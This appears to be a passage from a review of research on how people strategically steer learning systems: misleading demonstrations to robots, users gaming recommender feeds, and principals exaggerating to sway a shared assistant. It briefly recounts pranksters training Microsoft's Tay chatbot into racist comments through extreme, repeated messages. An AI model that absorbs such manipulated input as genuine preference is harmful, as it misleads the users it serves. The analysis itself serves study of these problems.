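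People learn from such demonstrations too. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed new participants paths from what appears to be the same tile data and asked them which colors were safe. The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator was trying to teach. Telling viewers that the demonstrator meant to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14. Most of the benefit came from the teacher's choice of path, and viewers could learn from it without knowing it was a lesson.

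These experiments show that people can teach through their actions without being told how. They are weaker evidence of how often people would teach unprompted, because the researchers asked participants to teach and paid them for it. Participants also gave up little by teaching. They lost no points for crossing safe tiles, and the two groups in the second experiment won about the same number of points. In the paperclip game the teacher has to give something up, as Treiman and colleagues' participants did when they rejected low offers. Another of the 2020 experiments came closer to this by deducting a point per step and letting demonstrators take risky jumps to show how certain tiles worked. Ho and colleagues report that only their full model, in which the demonstrator reasons about how an observer interprets intentions, predicted people's behavior in that experiment.

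The participants also believed they were teaching another person. People have a lifetime of practice at guessing how other people learn, but much less basis for guessing how a machine learns.

### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

A signal helps only if the learner reads it as the sender expects. Suppose the robot in the paperclip game responds to one of each item by flipping a coin to decide which to make 90 of, and its owner doesn't know this. The person with θ = 0.49 who makes one of each now gets 1 plus an average of 45, or 46 in total. The person would have done better to ignore the robot and make two staples, which would have brought 46.92.

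In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle like Sudoku, with tokens that varied in color, shape and size. In each of up to 25 rounds, a participant showed the robot three tokens. The robot learned only from what the tokens had in common or how they all differed, so three blue tokens taught it "blue" and three different shapes taught it that shapes should be unique. Nobody told the participants this. They also typed what they meant to teach, but the robot never saw it. If someone typed that they were teaching a rule about large tokens but showed three small ones, the robot would learn "small."

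The researchers varied the feedback people received from an automated supervisor. One group learned how well the robot's new knowledge matched their stated intention, another learned only whether the robot had learned anything, and the last got no such feedback. Their average scores were 10.5, 9.5 and 8.9 out of 13. The first group did clearly better than the group without feedback. Its advantage over the middle group is less certain, because it is significant at the 5% level only under a one-sided test, which counts evidence in just the direction the researchers predicted.

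People in all three groups mostly disagreed that they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, with average ratings between 2.1 and 2.3 on a five-point scale. The group that taught best gave the lowest rating and was also the most frustrated. Richter and colleagues suggest that the feedback this group received helped mainly by not rewarding people for lessons they had taught by accident. The users who judge their feed by whether it changed at all are in the same position as the middle group, since they can easily credit a change to the wrong action.

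A teacher can also understand how a learner draws inferences and still be wrong about what it is able or willing to do. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) analyze a learner that imitates demonstrations only within its own limits. In their example, collecting a star is worth 1 and a plus sign 0.9, so an expert goes to the nearest star and stays there. But this learner must avoid green cells. It copies the expert as closely as its limits permit and collects less reward than it would have from a demonstration it could follow. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows the limits never does worse than one who shows the ideal behavior. A teacher who doesn't know them and gets no feedback generally can't do better than ignoring them.

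*Show or Tell?* (2020) found that in a cooperative teaching game, teaching by language suffered more than teaching by demonstration when the teacher and learner didn't see the same things. However, demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

A teacher's accurate picture of the learner can go out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, consider a family that teaches a household robot to set the table. On Monday one person teaches it where the forks go. On Thursday someone else corrects where it puts the mug, and the first person, who doesn't know about the correction, later teaches it about the mug again. These family members agree about how to set the table, but people who want different things from one assistant face further problems.

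How much a learner loses from a repeated lesson depends on how much it could have learned instead. When a learner picks two arrangements and asks which is better, it doesn't know the answer, so on average it can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, or one bit of information. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out three quarters, or two bits. However, if another teacher has already ruled out the same three quarters, the pair adds nothing.

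Mirenzi and Admoni simulated this with learners that had to infer between 10 and 30 preference weights. To get close to the true preferences, a learner that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per weight, while teachers who always knew its current state needed about 0.8. Four teachers who took turns without seeing each other's lessons needed about 1.1, because their knowledge of the learner was outdated, but they still did better than a learner that chose its own questions. They needed about 0.95 when the learner began each teacher's turn by stating one of its beliefs, chosen to correct what that teacher was most likely to have missed. A statement that just summarized the learner's beliefs didn't help once there were 20 or more weights.

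In a test of the idea, 101 people taught a simulated robot to place a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate while taking turns with a hidden, simulated co-teacher. The robot's final knowledge was better with corrective statements than with no statements or with summaries, but the effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the difference between conditions, respectively. The participants' own lessons improved the robot's knowledge more with corrective statements than with no statements, but not more than with summaries.

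People in this study lacked facts about what the robot had already learned, but they didn't necessarily misunderstand how it learned. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni have worked on misunderstandings of how a robot learns. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) argues that confusing feedback from a learner can give its teacher false beliefs about both what it knows and how it learns. They propose a learner that keeps an estimate of what the teacher believes about it and chooses its feedback accordingly. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), such a learner tells a simulated teacher which rule the teacher seems to be trying to convey and which other rule would still fit the examples, so the teacher can see what is left to teach. Mirenzi and Admoni describe a related study in which feedback that allowed for human teachers' possible biases led them to give more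 informative lessons.

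## One user and a recommender that misreads strategic clicks

A household robot may treat a person's demonstration as a lesson, but recommenders are usually built on the exogeneity assumption and take each click as plain evidence of taste. In 2023, two groups of researchers studied what happens if users know this and adapt. Haupt and colleagues modeled many users who have a short time to show a platform what they like, while Cen and colleagues modeled one user and a platform that never stops learning.

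### A short early phase that decides the later feed

In Haupt and colleagues' model, the platform first commits to a policy, a rule that turns a user's viewing record into a recommendation. A new user then goes through a cold start, when the platform knows nothing about them and shows them a mix of videos. Finally, the platform applies its rule and recommends one type of content from then on.

Each user has a number θ for every type of content, which is the probability that they like a given video of that type. Watching a video they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike costs 1, and skipping is worth 0. The user chooses a, the share of the videos of that type to watch. They watch the ones they like first, so they sit through videos they dislike only if a is larger than θ. If the platform shows p videos of the type on average, the expected early payoff is:

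p × (2 × min(θ, a) − a)

This is highest at a = θ, when the user watches everything they like and nothing else. That is the myopic plan.

The later feed is worth W × θ to the user, where θ is the user's taste for whichever type the platform recommends and W = δ/(1 − δ). The discount factor δ is the value the user gives each later period relative to the one before. At δ = 0.8, W is 4.

The platform's only data is how many videos of each type the user watched, not the user's tastes or plan. Each count follows a Poisson distribution with an average of p × a. This distribution describes how often something happens when it has many small chances to happen. The count can be zero by bad luck, with probability e^(−p × a). A chess fan who would watch 0.8 chess videos on average watches none 45% of the time.

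The platform and the user receive the same payoff, so the platform has no incentive to exploit the user. Haupt and colleagues compare two versions of the platform. An anticipating platform knows how tastes are distributed and chooses its rule knowing that users will adapt to it. A naive platform assumes that viewing reflects users' true tastes, so it infers that a group that never watches comedy dislikes it.

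Users as a whole do at least as well with the anticipating platform as with the naive one, since the anticipating platform could always adopt the naive one's rule. But it would need to know people's true tastes, and most of its data come from users who are already adapting their behavior. Haupt and colleagues suggest relying on explicit feedback, because people can press "like" without having to choose between enjoyment now and a better feed later. This makes it easy to give likes honestly, but people can also easily distort them, as some did in the music experiment and the TikTok survey.

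The researchers prove that when the platform is naive, some users will depart from the myopic plan once they care enough about the later feed. The proof assumes that the platform serves at least two types of content, that no user is indifferent between them, and that no taste is exactly 0 or 1.

### Chess fans who skip comedy

A case with two groups shows how this happens. It keeps the pattern of tastes from Haupt and colleagues' example but changes the rest, because the example's published numbers contain errors (its "minority" makes up more than half of the users).

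| Probability of liking a video | Football | Comedy | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football fans (60% of users) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess fans (40% of users) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each user sees one early video of each type on average, and W is 5. Suppose chess fans skip all comedy. The naive platform then sees some users who watch only chess and others who watch football and comedy. Its best rule is to recommend chess to anyone who watched chess, and football to anyone who watched football or comedy. It also recommends chess to people who watched nothing, because 45% of chess fans watch nothing, compared with only 17% of football fans.

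Suppose a chess fan is deciding whether to watch comedy videos, which she also likes. If she skips them, she gets 0.8 from early chess videos and is certain to get a chess feed, worth 5 × 0.8 = 4, for a total of 4.8. If she watches them, she gets another 0.8 now, but there is a 25% chance that she will see some comedy she likes and no chess. In that case the platform gives her football, which is worth nothing to her. This risk lowers her total to about 4.61, so she skips comedy she would have enjoyed.

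Her problem comes from the other chess fans' behavior. If they all watched the comedy they like, the platform would learn that both groups enjoy it. Watching comedy would then no longer count against anyone, and the platform could safely recommend it to users whose records show neither football nor chess.

| Expected total payoff | Chess fan | Football fan |
|---|---|---|
| Chess fans skip comedy | 4.80 | 5.97 |
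| Everyone watches what they like | 5.60 | 6.43 |

Both groups are better off in the second row, and nobody there has a reason to change their behavior. But users can get stuck in the first row, because the platform misreads a fan who starts watching comedy when the others don't. Shared interests don't prevent this, because each user chooses with their own feed in mind, while the platform interprets comedy by what whole groups do. In the assistance game, one human and one robot could agree in advance on what an action means, but millions of users have no such agreement with a platform.

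Users may also exaggerate. Suppose only 20% of users are chess fans and both groups like just half of the comedy videos. Both groups now watch comedy equally often, so the platform can't use comedy viewing to tell them apart. Its best rule is to recommend football to anyone who watched no chess, since even a person who watched neither chess nor football is more than three times as likely to be a football fan as a chess fan. A chess fan who watches only the chess videos she likes has a 55% chance of getting a chess feed. If she also watches the ones she dislikes, her chance rises to 63%. She loses 0.2 in the early phase by doing this but gains about 0.33 later, so she watches every chess video and looks like a more devoted fan than she is.

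Haupt and colleagues also state a theorem that, with two groups, each member would be at least as well off if the others in the group stopped distorting their viewing. This is because the distortions give the platform an exaggerated picture of the group, which makes members who don't fit it harder to recognize. The first table of payoffs agrees with this, but the theorem is too strong as stated.

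Suppose again that 40% of the population are chess fans, and that both groups like half of the comedy videos and W is 4. Chess fans who all skip comedy get 4.0 each. If the other chess fans stopped skipping, the platform would start treating an empty record as a football fan's, and a chess fan could get at most about 3.1. Skipping comedy as a group helps the platform identify chess fans by their records, but it lowers football fans' payoff from 5.5 to 4.6.

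Minority tastes can also get more or less than their share of a feed when users don't click strategically. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies a well-meaning platform that measures users' types with some noise. If the noise affects both groups in the same way, the share of users who are served minority content is no larger than the minority's share of users. If the noise can differ between groups, it can be anywhere from zero to twice the minority's share. For example, suppose 10 of 100 users are in the minority, and a test flags those 10 and 10 others. A flagged user is equally likely to belong to either group, so the platform loses nothing by serving minority content to all 20.

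Chess fans who skip comedy skew the platform's measurements in this way. In the first case, the platform serves chess to all chess fans and 17% of football fans, so about half of its users get chess although only 40% are chess fans. This could easily lead the platform to overestimate how popular chess is.

### Three remedies and when they help

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes for a platform that doesn't know the true distribution of tastes. One is to favor minority content by treating the minority as larger than it appears in the data, for instance by copying some of its members' records before training. For two groups, they show that a minority that distorts its viewing can then do at least as well in the early phase. They show the same for the later phase, but with a different viewing plan, so they don't prove that one plan achieves both.

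This may hurt the majority. In the case with 20% chess fans, the platform would have to act as if more than half of its users were chess fans before it recommended chess to people who hadn't watched any. The 37% of football fans who happened to watch no football would then get a chess feed.

Another remedy is to promise not to learn from content that everyone likes. Haupt and colleagues call this an automatic incognito mode, because the app would turn it on for such videos and tell the user. They prove that if a type of content doesn't help tell users apart and someone is distorting their viewing of it, ignoring it can increase enjoyment in the early phase. In the first chess case, the promise gives everyone the better row of the table. In the case where skipping comedy helped chess fans, it would lower their payoff from 4.0 to about 3.1. The researchers acknowledge that the later feed may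 get worse because the platform has less evidence.

They also claim more broadly that being able to make such promises never reduces welfare. Their proof assumes that taking options away from a player can't create new equilibria, which is false for games in general. For example, if one prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma loses the option to confess, a new equilibrium appears in which only the other confesses. So the proof doesn't establish the claim, though the promise may still be a good idea.

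The remaining remedy is to choose better early content. Replacing one type of video with another that every group likes at least as much makes the cold start more enjoyable, as long as people watch the new type the same way they watched the old one. Replacing it with a type on which the groups differ more helps the platform classify people correctly, as long as they watch honestly. Often no replacement does both. In the chess case, nearly everyone enjoys comedy, which reveals little about them, and the chess videos that reveal a lot bore most users.

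The choice of content can also have effects well beyond the early phase. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* argues that the study's temporary campaign taught the platform about preferences it had found hard to learn, because the campaign showed people videos that the usual feed would have shown less often. The paper also points out that a feed has limited room, so less related categories may lose space.

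### A platform that never stops learning

Haupt and colleagues separate learning from recommending to keep the model simple. In Cen and colleagues' model, the two happen together for as long as the user stays. The platform has a finite list of user models, each giving the probability of every response to every item. At each step it recommends an item, observes the response and updates the probability of each model by Bayes' rule. The platform's algorithm then uses these probabilities to choose the next item. The user knows the list and the algorithm, and settles on a way of responding to each kind of item. The user and the platform can have different payoffs.

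Over time, the platform comes to rely on whichever models fit the user's behavior best, even if none of them fits well. Cen and colleagues use a result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii to work out which models these can be. A strategic user chooses the behavior that maximizes their payoff after the platform has settled, minus the effort of departing from myopic behavior. If the platform could settle on more than one belief, the user plans for the worst one.

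This focus on the long run is why Cen and colleagues think delaying updates won't stop people from steering. The viewer who skips a cat video worth 1 makes each of ten later items worth 0.2 more. If the viewer discounts each item by 10% relative to the one before, these gains add up to about 1.17, so skipping is worthwhile. If the platform waited for two more items before using the skip, the gains would shrink to about 0.95, and the viewer would click. But someone who cares only about the feed they end up with would skip however long the platform waited.

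Cen and colleagues assume that users are like this second viewer. That is plausible, but the music experiment didn't vary the delay, so it can't settle the question. People who notice that their feed takes weeks to respond might well stop trying to steer it.

### How steering helps the platform and then misleads it

Cen and colleagues illustrate the game with a platform that sorts films into horror and comedy. The platform has three models of how a viewer behaves: clicking only on horror, clicking only on comedy, and clicking on anything. It mostly recommends films that its current model predicts the viewer will click, and occasionally picks one at random. The platform earns 1 for every click. The viewer gains 1 by clicking on a film they like and loses 1 by clicking on one they dislike.

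Suppose there are ten horror films and ten comedies, and a viewer likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, her first click on a comedy rules out the model in which she clicks only on horror, because that model gives the click a probability of zero. The platform settles on the model in which she clicks on anything, and she likes only half of what it shows her. If she ignores the two comedies she likes, the platform settles on the horror-only model, and she likes about 80% of what it shows her. The platform also benefits, as its click rate rises from 50% to about 80%.

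They prove that strategic behavior never hurts the platform in this setting. More generally, it can't hurt when the user and the platform have the same payoff, or when the platform gains from engagement and the user gains or loses the same amount depending on whether they like the item. In effect, the viewer is correcting for a list of models that is too crude to describe her. These results assume that the platform keeps the same algorithm and list.

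Suppose the platform considers demoting films that it classes as toxic, and that these are the eight horror films she likes and the eight comedies she doesn't. Because she clicks on 80% of horror films and never on comedies, the platform predicts that her click rate will stay at about 80%. But the horror feed would now contain mostly films she dislikes, and the comedy feed mostly films she likes. She would switch to clicking only on comedies, and her click rate would approach 100%. The platform can't predict this because she has been hiding her taste for comedy.

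A longer list of models wouldn't solve the problem. Cen and colleagues prove that even a platform that can represent any behavior almost perfectly may be badly wrong about what would happen under an algorithm nearly identical to its own. With myopic users, the error shrinks as the list becomes finer, because these users behave the same way under both algorithms. For strategic users, the proof shows only that some tastes and some new algorithm produce the large error, not how often a real platform would encounter them.

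Adding models can even lower the platform's payoff. Suppose another viewer likes five of the ten horror films and one comedy, and the horror-only model predicts that its viewer will click on nearly every horror film. She skips half of them, so the model fits her poorly, but it still fits her better than the other two do. By ignoring the comedy she likes, she gets a horror feed and clicks on 50% of it.

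Now the platform adds a fourth model, of a viewer who clicks on nine out of ten films of any kind. Skipped films count much less against this model, so it replaces the horror-only model and the platform gives her a mixed feed. She could get the horror feed back only by clicking on nearly all the horror films, including the five she dislikes, which would cancel out her enjoyment. So she stops steering and clicks on the six films out of 20 that she likes. The platform's click rate falls from 50% to 30%, although its new model fits her old behavior better.

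### What makes an algorithm trustworthy

Cen and colleagues conclude that platforms should remove the reasons for strategic behavior instead of trying to outsmart it. They call a platform κ-trustworthy for a user when it meets two conditions:

- The user can't get a higher long-run payoff by behaving strategically than by behaving myopically.
- A user who behaves myopically gets a long-run payoff of at least κ.

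The first condition alone isn't enough. A video site that recommends only videos everyone hates gives nobody a reason to steer, because ignoring every video is the best plan both now and later. The second condition rules out such a site for any κ above zero.

By this definition, the platform with three film models isn't trustworthy for the horror fan, who gets 50% by clicking honestly and 80% by hiding her taste for comedy. It would be trustworthy for her if it could recognize the particular comedies she likes and recommend them alongside horror. A platform can therefore be trustworthy for one person and not for another. The definition covers only part of what people mean by trust, since Cen and colleagues deliberately leave out reputation and how honest the platform seems.

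They give three reasons why users might steer. The platform may have no model that fits the user, it may lack information that changes from day to day, such as the user's mood, or its algorithm may respond badly to honest behavior, for example by flooding the feed after one click. They recommend letting users choose among several algorithms and giving them easy ways to say what's wrong. Someone in the mood for junk can then pick a feed that suits that mood without the platform inferring that they always want junk.

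Both recommendations are sensible, but neither guarantees honest behavior. If the platform also learns from which feed a person picks, that person has a reason to choose strategically. Feedback buttons have the same weakness, since the experiment by Cen's group found that people use them more when they believe the buttons count.

### What users have to know

In both models, users know exactly how the platform learns. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that real users rely on folk theories. Cen and colleagues call full knowledge a strong assumption, but expect the effects they describe to get worse when users know less.

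That is probably right for the harm to the platform's data, but it is less convincing for the finding that steering helps the platform. Suppose the horror fan avoids clicking on comedies, but the platform ignores clicks and learns only from how long she looks at each description, which she doesn't think to control. She still gets the mixed feed but clicks on only eight of its 20 films. The platform's click rate drops from 50% to 40%, and she has given up two films she likes without getting a better feed.

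*Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) makes the opposite assumption about what users know. It models a platform that decides whose posts each user sees, where the posts help people decide whether to join a collective action. Users see their feed and how many others see each post, but don't try to work out why the platform chose that feed. The paper describes this assumption as natural for large platforms, where nobody can observe the algorithm. These users can't steer the platform, but the platform can raise or lower participation by choosing what to reveal to whom. Most people are probably somewhere in between, with a rough idea of which actions affect what they see.

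Publishing the algorithm would make the assumption that users know it more realistic, but it isn't always good for users. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) studies shoppers who search through products in an order that a platform influences. When shoppers know how the platform decides which product to display prominently, a product's prominence gives them information. The platform can then use prominence to change what they believe as well as what they look at first. The paper is about buying, not teaching a recommender, but it shows that a platform may benefit when users understand its algorithm.

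Shirali's 2025 model reverses the order of moves. Users first commit to a way of behaving, and the algorithm, which is assumed to have enough data to know that behavior, responds as best it can. The closer the alternatives are in value, the further ahead a user must look. If calm music is worth 1 to a listener and the distracting singer 0.9, the listener must look more than ten steps ahead to make refusing the singer worthwhile. If the singer is worth 0.5, two steps are enough. These figures apply to listeners whose tastes are too rare to influence the algorithm's default. When enough users share a taste, they can change the recommendations by refusing only some of the time, so people with unusual tastes carry the heaviest burden, as they do in Haupt and colleagues' model.

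Some users may not need to understand the algorithm to limit how much it shifts their opinions. They can watch their own views and click less when they notice them drifting. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) found through analysis and simulations that consuming less over time can also limit the drift. Their follow-up paper leaves open what happens if the platform in turn adapts to the opinion shifts.

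The models also differ in how much other people matter. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* criticizes existing models of strategic users for ignoring that one person's recommendations depend on everyone else's behavior. The criticism is fair for Cen and colleagues' game, which has a single user. It fits Haupt and colleagues' model less well, since their chess fan skips comedy only because other chess fans do. However, nobody in that model can get the whole group to stop skipping it.

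## Several people steering one shared assistant

Haupt and colleagues' chess and football fans affect one another's recommendations, but each still gets a separate feed. A household robot, or a chatbot that answers everyone the same way, has to settle on one behavior for people who want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended the assistance game to this situation in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In a follow-up with the same title, published later that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions under which people would teach such a robot honestly.

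A multi-principal assistance game has one robot and several people, its principals. Each person knows their own reward, but the robot has to learn everyone's. The robot aims to maximize some combination of these rewards, usually the total, though it could instead maximize the reward of whoever is worst off. Teaching the robot helps both it and the person when there is only one principal, but when there are several, one may gain at the others' expense by teaching it something false.

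Both papers focus on a two-phase version in which everyone first demonstrates what they would like done, and then the robot acts. Each person's payoff combines what they get from their own demonstration with what they get from the robot's behavior, and a weight sets how much the first matters relative to the second.

### Demonstrations as votes

If people care only about the robot's later behavior, a demonstration works like a vote. Suppose three housemates teach a robot how to spend its evenings, and it does whatever most of them demonstrated, breaking ties at random. One housemate values cleaning at 0.5, cooking at 0.4 and gardening at 0.1. If the other two demonstrate cooking and gardening, an honest demonstration of cleaning leads to a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Demonstrating cooking gets her 0.4. But if the others demonstrate cleaning and gardening, she should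 demonstrate cleaning, which gets her 0.5.

The robot's rule is therefore not a straightforward mechanism, a procedure in which each person has one strategy that is best whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that when chance plays no part, a straightforward mechanism must either let one person decide or limit the possible outcomes to two. In 1978 he showed that adding chance helps only a little, because the mechanism must then be a lottery over procedures that either choose between two fixed outcomes or let one person choose from a menu.

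Fickinger and colleagues apply both theorems to learning from demonstrations. Each person submits one of finitely many paths the robot could take, and the robot's learning method uses these submissions to choose its own path. When people care little about the demonstrations themselves, any method that considers everyone's wishes and can choose among more than two outcomes gives somebody a reason to mislead the robot, unless it uses a lottery of Gibbard's kind. For instance, the robot could draw one housemate's name and copy that person. Nobody would gain by lying, but the robot might garden every evening for one enthusiast when all three housemates would have been happy with cooking.

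### How much to exaggerate

Gibbard's theorem doesn't tell a person which lie to choose. Fickinger and colleagues work it out exactly for the kind of learner that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' teaching rule was designed for, which tries to match the feature totals of the paths it is shown. With N people, it pools their demonstrations and aims for

(φ(τ₁) + φ(τ₂) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N

where φ(τ₁) is the list of feature totals in the first person's path, and so on. Someone whose ideal totals are φ* wants this average to equal φ*. Multiplying both sides by N and moving the other people's totals across gives the demonstration to aim for:

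φ(own path) = N · φ* − (the sum of what the others showed)

Often no possible path has exactly these totals, so the person picks the closest one. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find the best path quickly even in large problems. This learner therefore lacks a protection that some designers of voting systems hope for, which is that people won't manipulate a system if the best lie is too hard to compute. A human demonstrator would still need to know what the others showed and how the robot learns, or settle for exaggerating in the right direction.

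Suppose two colleagues share an assistant that writes their newsletter, and it learns how formal to be by averaging the drafts they show it. On a scale where higher numbers are more formal, one colleague shows it a draft at 0.2, and the other wants the newsletter at 0.7. If she shows it a draft at 0.7, the assistant writes at 0.45. To get 0.7, she has to show it a draft at 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2, which is more formal than anything she would want to read. In a group of ten where the other nine show drafts at 0.2, she would have to show one at 10 × 0.7 − 9 × 0.2 = 5.2.

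The first colleague can do the same. If his ideal is 0.2, his best answer to her 1.2 is −0.8, her best answer to that is 2.2, and neither has a reason to stop. If the scale runs only from 0 to 1, they end up at opposite ends and the assistant writes at 0.5. This is close to the honest compromise of 0.45, but the drafts now show only the direction of each person's taste.

Fickinger and colleagues simulated such behavior on a 5 by 6 grid with three features and 40-step paths. The strategic person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the other person cared only about the first feature, which the strategic person also liked, the best demonstration the search program found was to behave normally. When the other person cared only about the third feature, the program found a different path, which changed the rewards the robot inferred and the route it took. The comparison covers only two simulated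 pairs, but it suggests that people distort their demonstrations because they disagree, not simply because they share a robot.

The follow-up gives a real example, Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn conversation from the tweets it received. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues point out that Tay was learning from people who knew it was learning, rather than from ordinary conversation. The pranksters also disagreed with Microsoft and other users about what Tay should say, and they steered it by sending extreme messages and by sending many of them. The exaggeration formula describes only the extreme messages. A limit on messages per person would have helped with the number of messages but not with their content.

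### Making a false demonstration expensive

The formula assumes that people don't care what they do while demonstrating, but they often do, because the demonstration is itself useful work. In the follow-up, Fickinger and colleagues call a game collegial if people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions. People who lie about their preferences in such a game give up some of that reward.

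To see how this works, suppose the newsletter's second colleague sends out her own draft as well. She loses the square of its distance from 0.7, multiplied by a weight b, and also the square of the assistant's distance from 0.7. If she shows x, her total loss is

b(x − 0.7)² + ((x + 0.2)/2 − 0.7)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives her best draft:

x = (1.4b + 0.6) / (2b + 0.5)

| Weight on her own draft (b) | What she shows | What the assistant does |
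|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.451 |

She overshoots her ideal by 0.25/(2b + 0.5), which shrinks as b grows but never reaches zero. The harm to her own draft grows with the square of her exaggeration, while the effect on the assistant grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration is always worthwhile.

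If both colleagues exaggerate at b = 1, they show about 0.08 and 0.83, and the assistant writes at 0.45, the same as if both had been honest. Both have made their own drafts worse without changing how the assistant writes. But neither can safely stop, because the assistant would then move toward the one who kept exaggerating. The incentive to exaggerate is weaker in larger groups. At b = 1, with nine others showing 0.2, she would show only about 0.74, because her draft makes up a tenth of the average.

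Fickinger and colleagues prove a stronger result for whole-number rewards. They state that every mechanism is straightforward if no single action is worth more than M and people weight their own demonstrations by more than M. This is because a dishonest demonstration loses the person at least one point, multiplied by the weight, and the robot can't make up for more than M.

However, M limits the reward for one step, and a robot that acts for T steps can deliver up to T × M, so the bound must grow with the length of the robot's task. Suppose action A is worth 1 to a person and action B is worth 0, so M is 1. Her weight is 2, which satisfies the stated condition, and both she and the robot act for ten steps. The robot does A throughout if she starts with the same action as another person did, and otherwise does B throughout. An honest demonstration, all A, earns her 2 × 10 = 20, plus 10 if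 the other person started with A. If the other person started with B, she does better by starting with B and then doing A, which earns 18 + 10 = 28. So her best demonstration depends on what the other person did. With a weight above 10, starting with B would lose her more than the 10 she could gain from the robot.

The result also requires each person to have a single best demonstration. Someone with two equally good favorites can choose between them strategically without giving a worse demonstration, although either choice is honest in the ordinary sense.

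When rewards can take any value, the required weight also depends on the gap between a person's best action and the next best, and it rises without limit as that gap shrinks. The newsletter colleague never becomes fully honest because there is always another draft almost as good as her ideal.

The first paper gives people another reason to be honest by having them take many turns. Each person controls the robot T times, and then the robot acts once on its own. Suppose a person's favorite action is worth 0.6 and the next best is worth 0.4, so they lose 0.2 on each dishonest turn. After more than three such turns, they have lost more than the 0.6 they could gain from the robot's action. So if there are more than 30 turns, anyone who lies on more than a tenth of them would have done better to be honest throughout.

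This argument doesn't rule out an occasional lie, because a person who lies once still loses only 0.2. The robot can make occasional lies useless by counting only the action that each person chose most often. To mislead it, a person would then have to lie on at least half of their turns. If each person's favorite action is worth less than 0.6 and beats their second choice by more than 0.2, six turns each are enough to make honesty the best plan whatever the others do.

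### How many people still have a reason to lie

Even when the weight on a person's own action is too small to guarantee honesty, it leaves fewer people with a reason to lie. Both papers calculate this for three people and three actions under the housemates' rule, assuming that each person's values for the three actions add up to 1. According to the follow-up, when only the robot's action matters, a third of all possible sets of values give a person a reason to hide their favorite in some situation. When the person's own action counts as much as the robot's, the share falls to a ninth. That is a drop of two ninths, but the first paper reports that switching from announcing to demonstrating removes one ninth.

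The housemates' example shows that the follow-up's figures are correct. A person has a reason to lie only when the other two split between that person's second and third choices. Voting honestly then gives the person 1/3 on average, and voting for the second choice gives its value, so lying is better if the second choice is worth more than 1/3. This holds for a third of all sets of values. If the person's own action counts equally, honesty gives the value of the favorite plus 1/3, and lying gives twice the value of the second choice. Lying is then better for only a ninth of the sets. The first paper probably reported the share that remained as the share removed.

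The housemate who values cleaning at 0.5 and cooking at 0.4 is one of those who become honest, because demonstrating cleaning now gets her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, compared with 0.8 for cooking. The shares describe possible tastes, not how often people would lie. A housemate with a reason to lie in one situation may never face it.

### What honest demonstrations leave out

An honest demonstration reveals a person's favorite but not how much more they like it than the alternatives. The follow-up gives a case with two people and three actions:

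| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Action 2 is best for the pair, but neither person ever demonstrates it. A robot that watches them and then commits to one of the demonstrated actions loses 0.2 of the total every time it acts. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, this accumulated loss, called regret, can grow in proportion to the time the robot is in use. With one person who always picks their favorite, the same robot has no regret.

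The proof assumes that people never make mistakes when choosing. Under the noisy-choice formula, a person who values two actions at 0.6 and 0.4 sometimes picks the second, and does so more often the closer the two values are. With enough observations, a robot could use these mistakes to estimate how strongly people prefer one action to another. But people who understood this would have a reason to appear more decisive than they are.

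Fickinger and colleagues instead design a robot that gets people to reveal their whole ranking. It asks each person in turn to choose an action and carries it out only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so people work down their lists from the top. An action gets one point each time it is someone's first choice, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. After each round, the robot has a small chance of stopping and picking an action at random. If it reaches the end, which happens half the time, it picks each action with probability proportional to its points.

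Each person does best by ranking the actions honestly, because points given to a less preferred action only take probability away from a better one. The points lottery is equivalent to drawing a person and a number k at random, then picking at random from that person's top k actions. It is therefore one of the lotteries that Gibbard's theorem permits.

The drawback is imprecision, which the researchers measure by distortion, the best possible total reward divided by the robot's average total, in the worst case. They show that with M actions, distortion grows no faster than √(M log M). This improves on choosing at random, which could do M times worse than the best choice, but with a thousand actions the formula still gives about 83. The result guarantees only that the robot does better than guessing, not that it finds a good compromise.

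### When the assistant does most of the work

These remedies depend on people's own actions mattering to them, and those actions matter less when the assistant is useful. In the paperclip game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items and the robot makes up to 100. If the newsletter colleague writes one draft for every twenty from the assistant, b is 0.05 and she shows 1.12, nearly as extreme as if her own draft didn't count. In the follow-up's gridworld, the strategic person became honest only when the weight on their own demonstration rose above 100. That number isn't directly comparable with b, because the program weighed reward against squared distances between feature totals, but the demonstration clearly had to matter a great deal before the person was honest.

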